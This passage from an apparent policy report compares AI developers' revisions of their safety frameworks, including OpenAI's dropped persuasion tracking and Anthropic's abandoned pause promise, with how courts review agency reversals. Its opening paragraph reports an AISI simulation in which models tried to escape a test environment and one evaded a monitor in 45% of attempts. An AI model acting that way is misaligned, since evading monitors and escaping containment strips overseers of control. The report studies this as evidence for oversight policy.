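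Reassuring findings go out of date too. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. AISI ran a simulation in which models tried to get out of a weakly guarded test environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, while the earlier models had stayed below 15%, 凤凰网 reports. The version AISI tested had no safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. Still, an agency that had relied on such a monitor a year earlier would have to reconsider. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

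The agency therefore can't justify a repeal just by saying that the technology has changed. It has to say which finding has changed, and in which direction. It also has to be consistent: if a two-year-old finding of danger is too old to trust, a test of one current model is a poor basis for a permanent repeal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limits of its own assessment the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

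In the invented case, the agency lifted the whole ban, but the good scores support a narrower change. The agency could approve the model it tested and require each more capable successor to pass the same tests. If it lifts the whole ban instead, it has to explain how one model's scores are evidence about models that nobody has built yet.

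## When AI developers loosen their own safety commitments

The companies that build frontier AI models set most of the safeguards on them. They publish their main promises in safety frameworks, which list the model capabilities that trigger each safeguard. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require a company to explain why it weakens such a promise. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to give a reason, but it has not assigned anyone to judge whether the reason is good. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best-known promises in documents separate from the ones they wrote to comply with California's law.

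### California's duty to give a justification

The duty comes from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

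A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. Unlike an agency repealing a rule, the developer can make the change before explaining it, and without consulting anyone.

Suppose a developer has promised that outsiders will test every new model before release, and the testers are running late. If the developer releases the model anyway, it violates its framework and the state can penalize it. If it deletes the promise first, it can probably release the model lawfully and publish its reasons four weeks later. But it would have trouble hiding the change for that long, because the law also requires each new model to come with a report summarizing how far outside evaluators were involved.

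Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The law doesn't define "justification", and no clause requires an official or a court to assess one. The Attorney General can sue over a failure to publish a "compliant document", and could argue that a notice reading only "we have updated our approach" contains no justification. A case against a developer that gave a genuine but weak reason would be much harder to win.

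The law may do more about false reasons, like the one the Commerce Department gave for the census question. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company could be liable if it cited a new safety study as its reason for loosening a commitment when its real reason was to meet a launch date, but someone would have to prove that. The law makes proof a little easier by forbidding developers to retaliate against employees who work on serious safety incidents and report a violation to the Attorney General.

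### New York and the European Union

New York copied the duty almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) rules out private lawsuits, as California's law effectively does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level.

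Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code requires a changelog for every update to a developer's safety framework, not just for material ones.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must explain | Material changes | Material changes | "How and why" it made any update |
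| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | The AI Office gets the full new text within five business days |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Who could set a standard for the reasons | No one in particular | A new state office with power to make rules | The AI Office, when it checks compliance |

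The EU comes closest to reviewing the reasons themselves. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, receives the unredacted framework. The code requires a developer to keep the most serious risks at a level it can justify as acceptable and to keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art". An official can therefore ask whether a change serves those aims, much as a court asks whether a repeal fits its statute. But the developer can make a change without the AI Office's approval. The code is also voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

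The state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Which document the duty covers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. In it, the company identifies the document as its framework under California's law and promises to publish a justification for any material update within 30 days. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls that framework "the foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

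Anthropic also deals with California's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks", as it explains in a footnote to its main safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). So if either company weakens its better-known document, it can argue that it owes California no justification.

The sensible case for this arrangement is that a company facing penalties for missing its voluntary targets might stop setting them. But the companies use their voluntary documents to make promises that go beyond the law, so changes to those documents most need explaining.

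The Attorney General might not accept the companies' labels. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. The companies could answer that the duty to justify changes applies to the document they publish to comply with the law. Anthropic could add that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" for more extreme harms than the law does. Either reading seems possible.

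### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a major revision to their safety commitments that can be tested against the questions courts ask of agencies. This analogy is the report's own argument, and the questions don't bind either company.

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policies, describes it as limiting the development or release of models according to their level of risk. OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, and could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower in every category.

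In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its earlier framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk, and planned to address them through its usage rules and by monitoring how people used its models.

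**Admitting the change.** OpenAI disclosed that it was moving persuasion out of the framework, but it presented the revision mostly as an improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and stronger requirements for safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained at the time that the company's list of changes didn't mention dropping the requirement to test fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular purpose). If he was right, that part of the revision would fail the first requirement of *Fox*, because nobody can tell from silence whether a company knew it was dropping a promise.

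**OpenAI's reason covers only part of its promise.** OpenAI explained its reasoning about manipulation more fully in its 2026 governance framework, writing that "many of the risks" are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand. This is plausible for propaganda campaigns, which a company can often see developing on its own service. But OpenAI didn't claim it for all of the risks, and monitoring doesn't work for models whose weights a developer has published. OpenAI could have kept the tests for those models, and an agency that dropped the whole category for this reason would have to explain why it hadn't kept them.

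OpenAI once considered persuasion dangerous enough to block a release. To address that judgment, it would need to explain whether it now thinks the danger is smaller or easier to manage in another way. Its later account mostly supports the second explanation. Manipulation is also back in the governance framework as one of four risk categories, although OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set risk levels only for the other three.

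Election officials and researchers may have relied on OpenAI's promise to do this kind of testing and so not done it themselves. OpenAI could have asked them about this before it made the change.

Some critics suspected other motives. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, a safety executive at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* pointed out that OpenAI revised the framework right before releasing its o3 model. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's stated reasons were false, and a court wouldn't set aside an agency's decision on that evidence.

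### Anthropic gives up an unconditional promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of model capability with levels of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

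On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but it will not commit to meeting that standard alone.

Anthropic admitted the main change clearly. It wrote that this "represents a change from our previous RSP" and described the old commitment accurately, which was about as direct as the FCC's acknowledgment that it had changed its policy on swearing. Anthropic documented the smaller changes less carefully. Its policy requires a changelog recording the differences between versions, but the entry for version 3 only calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3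 but not for version 3.0, so anyone who wants to know which smaller promises disappeared has to compare the two texts.

Anthropic said that a March 2025 update to its safety commitments "clarifies" its thresholds. Further down the same entry, it disclosed that it had decided to drop a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, and it gave a reason. A hurried reader could easily have missed this.

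### What Anthropic's reasons defeat

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) went through what it had expected in 2023 and what had happened since. This is more than many agencies do when they contradict earlier findings. It gave three main reasons why the old policy had become hard to follow:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
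- **Slow governments.** It had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards it couldn't build alone.** A RAND report described the strongest level of security against theft of a model's weights as "currently not possible", and likely to need help from the national security community.

None of these reasons is enough by itself to justify dropping the pause. Unclear thresholds could be a reason to write better ones, or to assume the worst when in doubt, as Anthropic says it did. If the safeguards are impossible to build, the old promise would require a very long pause, which is a severe consequence but the one the promise was meant to have.

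Competition is the reason that does apply to the pause. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses, its 1% disappears, so the pause makes things worse only if it raises the combined risk from the other two from 2% to above 3%, perhaps because they take fewer precautions or lose the benefit of the third company's research. Anthropic gave no estimate of this kind, and probably nobody could make a reliable one. Under *Fox*, an agency could rely on a prediction, but it would have to explain why it expected the effect to be so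 large.

Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which raises the question from *State Farm* of why the company acted now instead of waiting.

### The alternatives Anthropic had

As an alternative, Anthropic openly considered defining the safeguards for its higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply with them, but it rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It also avoided NHTSA's mistake of dropping a part that still worked. It had introduced its third level of protection in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and in version 3 it promised to maintain or improve that protection.

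The old policy already contained another alternative. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change in a personal capacity. He writes that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise to pause and used this exception only when a careless rival moved ahead. Its staff would then have remained under pressure to finish safeguards on time, an effect Anthropic counts among the old policy's successes.

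Anthropic answered that it preferred to acknowledge the problem before its models reached the higher levels. This is a respectable reason, because if it had waited and dropped the promise a week before launching a model, the public would have had good grounds to suspect that the launch was the real motive. An agency that gave Anthropic's explanation would probably survive narrow review, though it would do better to discuss the exception directly.

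Anthropic also adopted narrower promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and Anthropic has not matched them. PC Gamer reported that softer language had replaced explicit references to pausing, but its account misses these commitments. The commitments still leave a large gap, because neither applies if three companies are level with one another and only two are careful. The old policy covered that situation, which may be the most likely one.

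Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026, when version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* made clear that it might pause in other circumstances too. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider" doing so. That is an intention, and it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Who relied on the promise

Critics of version 3 have argued most about reliance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asks how far the company broke its promises or benefited from people's reactions to them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that none of the Anthropic employees they talked to about the old policy said it depended on other companies doing the same. At most, the employees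 said that Anthropic would revise it as it learned more, which the commenter considers "drastically different".

Karnofsky points to the warning in the old text but concedes that it was "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself. If the Supreme Court's approach to the DACA disclaimer applied here, the warning would weaken any claim of reliance without ruling it out, and the impression Anthropic gave would count against the company.

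Anthropic had also wanted the policy to influence others. The company lists among the policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and that governments drew on the same principles. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A legislator might have settled for a transparency law partly because the leading companies had already promised to stop if things became dangerous. An engineer might have chosen a job at Anthropic over a better-paid one for the same reason.

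In its announcement, Anthropic didn't discuss anyone who might have relied on the promise in this way. It published version 3 on the day it took effect, so nobody outside the company had time to respond beforehand. Giving a month's notice would have done Anthropic little harm, because the situation it was preparing for had not arisen.

Anthropic explained a smaller change quite well in version 3.4. It had previously shared complete risk reports with all its regular staff. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. The rest of the staff still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic named the change, gave a reason that fits it, and kept as much of the old practice as that reason allowed. Not every revision loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that advises on changes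 to the policy, the power to request outside review of the reports.

### The case for asking companies the courts' questions

Mowshowitz, Karnofsky and GovAI discuss what Anthropic promised and whether it should have changed course. Their arguments don't depend on administrative law, but the questions courts ask about agency reversals make some of those arguments easier to settle.

Silent changes are the clearest example. People can disagree about whether a new framework is stronger overall, especially if the company has completely rewritten it. It is much easier to check whether the company listed each promise it dropped, because a critic only needs to compare the old and new texts. The company can also fix any omission quickly.

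The questions also show where a company's reasons cover less than the change they are supposed to justify. OpenAI's point about monitoring applies to models it runs on its own servers. Anthropic's point about impossible security doesn't by itself explain why it gave up the pause. A reader can accept everything each company says and still see what it has left unexplained, which is more useful than arguing in general about whether the company cares about safety.

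Companies might also benefit. Because Anthropic admitted that it was giving up a commitment, its critics could argue about competition, which is the real issue. If it had described version 3 as a clarification, they would have spent more time trying to prove that anything had changed.

### Why companies are different

The most basic difficulty is that no statute sets the purpose of a company's framework. Judges ask whether an agency's reasons serve the aims that Congress set, but a company can usually lawfully consider revenue as well. Anthropic writes that it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Readers can hold a company to a stated aim like this, but the company can rewrite it as easily as its promises.

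Critics of version 3 also can't see Anthropic's own files, so they can judge only whether its explanation is coherent, not whether it leaves out awkward evidence. By contrast, when Judge Lin reviewed the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, she could compare an official's memo with the friendly email he sent days later. Anthropic's outside reviewers might reduce the problem, since they see reports with few redactions and publish a view on "analytical rigor". But the policy requires a review only in limited circumstances, and the reviewers assess reports on risk, not changes to the policy.

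A company may respond to criticism by promising less. Some scholars make a similar complaint about judicial review of agencies, but an agency often has a statutory duty to regulate, whereas a company can write a vaguer document. Version 3 already moves in this direction. Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. If Karnofsky is right, demanding a full explanation for every broken commitment would encourage companies to make fewer commitments, though people would also lose less when one changed.

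California and New York limit this tactic a little by requiring a framework that covers ten subjects, including outside testing and the security of model weights. But neither state sets a minimum standard for most of them, so a developer can comply by describing a weak approach and following it.

Competition is also a more legitimate reason for a company than for most safety agencies. The agency with the hypothetical saw rule could not repeal it to help domestic saw makers, but an AI developer has to pay for its research, and its rivals' actions can change whether a pause makes anyone safer. So the last of the five questions, whether the law allows the reason, mostly does not apply to developers.

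The other four still help to separate the claim that a pause would lose the company customers from the claim that it would make the world more dangerous. Companies can easily confuse the two. The first may be true and still be a poor reason to accept more risk on everyone else's behalf. The second is a much better reason, but it needs evidence about what rivals would do. Anthropic made the second claim, so critics are entitled to ask for that evidence.

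Critics of an AI developer can also be stricter than a court reviewing an agency. Judges defer to an agency partly because Congress gave it the authority to decide and elections give the public some control over it. Neither reason applies to an AI developer, so critics who find its explanation coherent can still conclude that the change was wrong.

New York's new office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and it might define a justification as a list of each commitment the developer has dropped or weakened, the reason for each change, and any earlier finding the developer no longer accepts. Officials could then check whether a justification was complete without deciding whether the change was wise. Such a rule would also make it harder to hide a dropped promise in a rewrite. But it would do little about promises in voluntary documents unless the office decided that those documents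 also count as frameworks.
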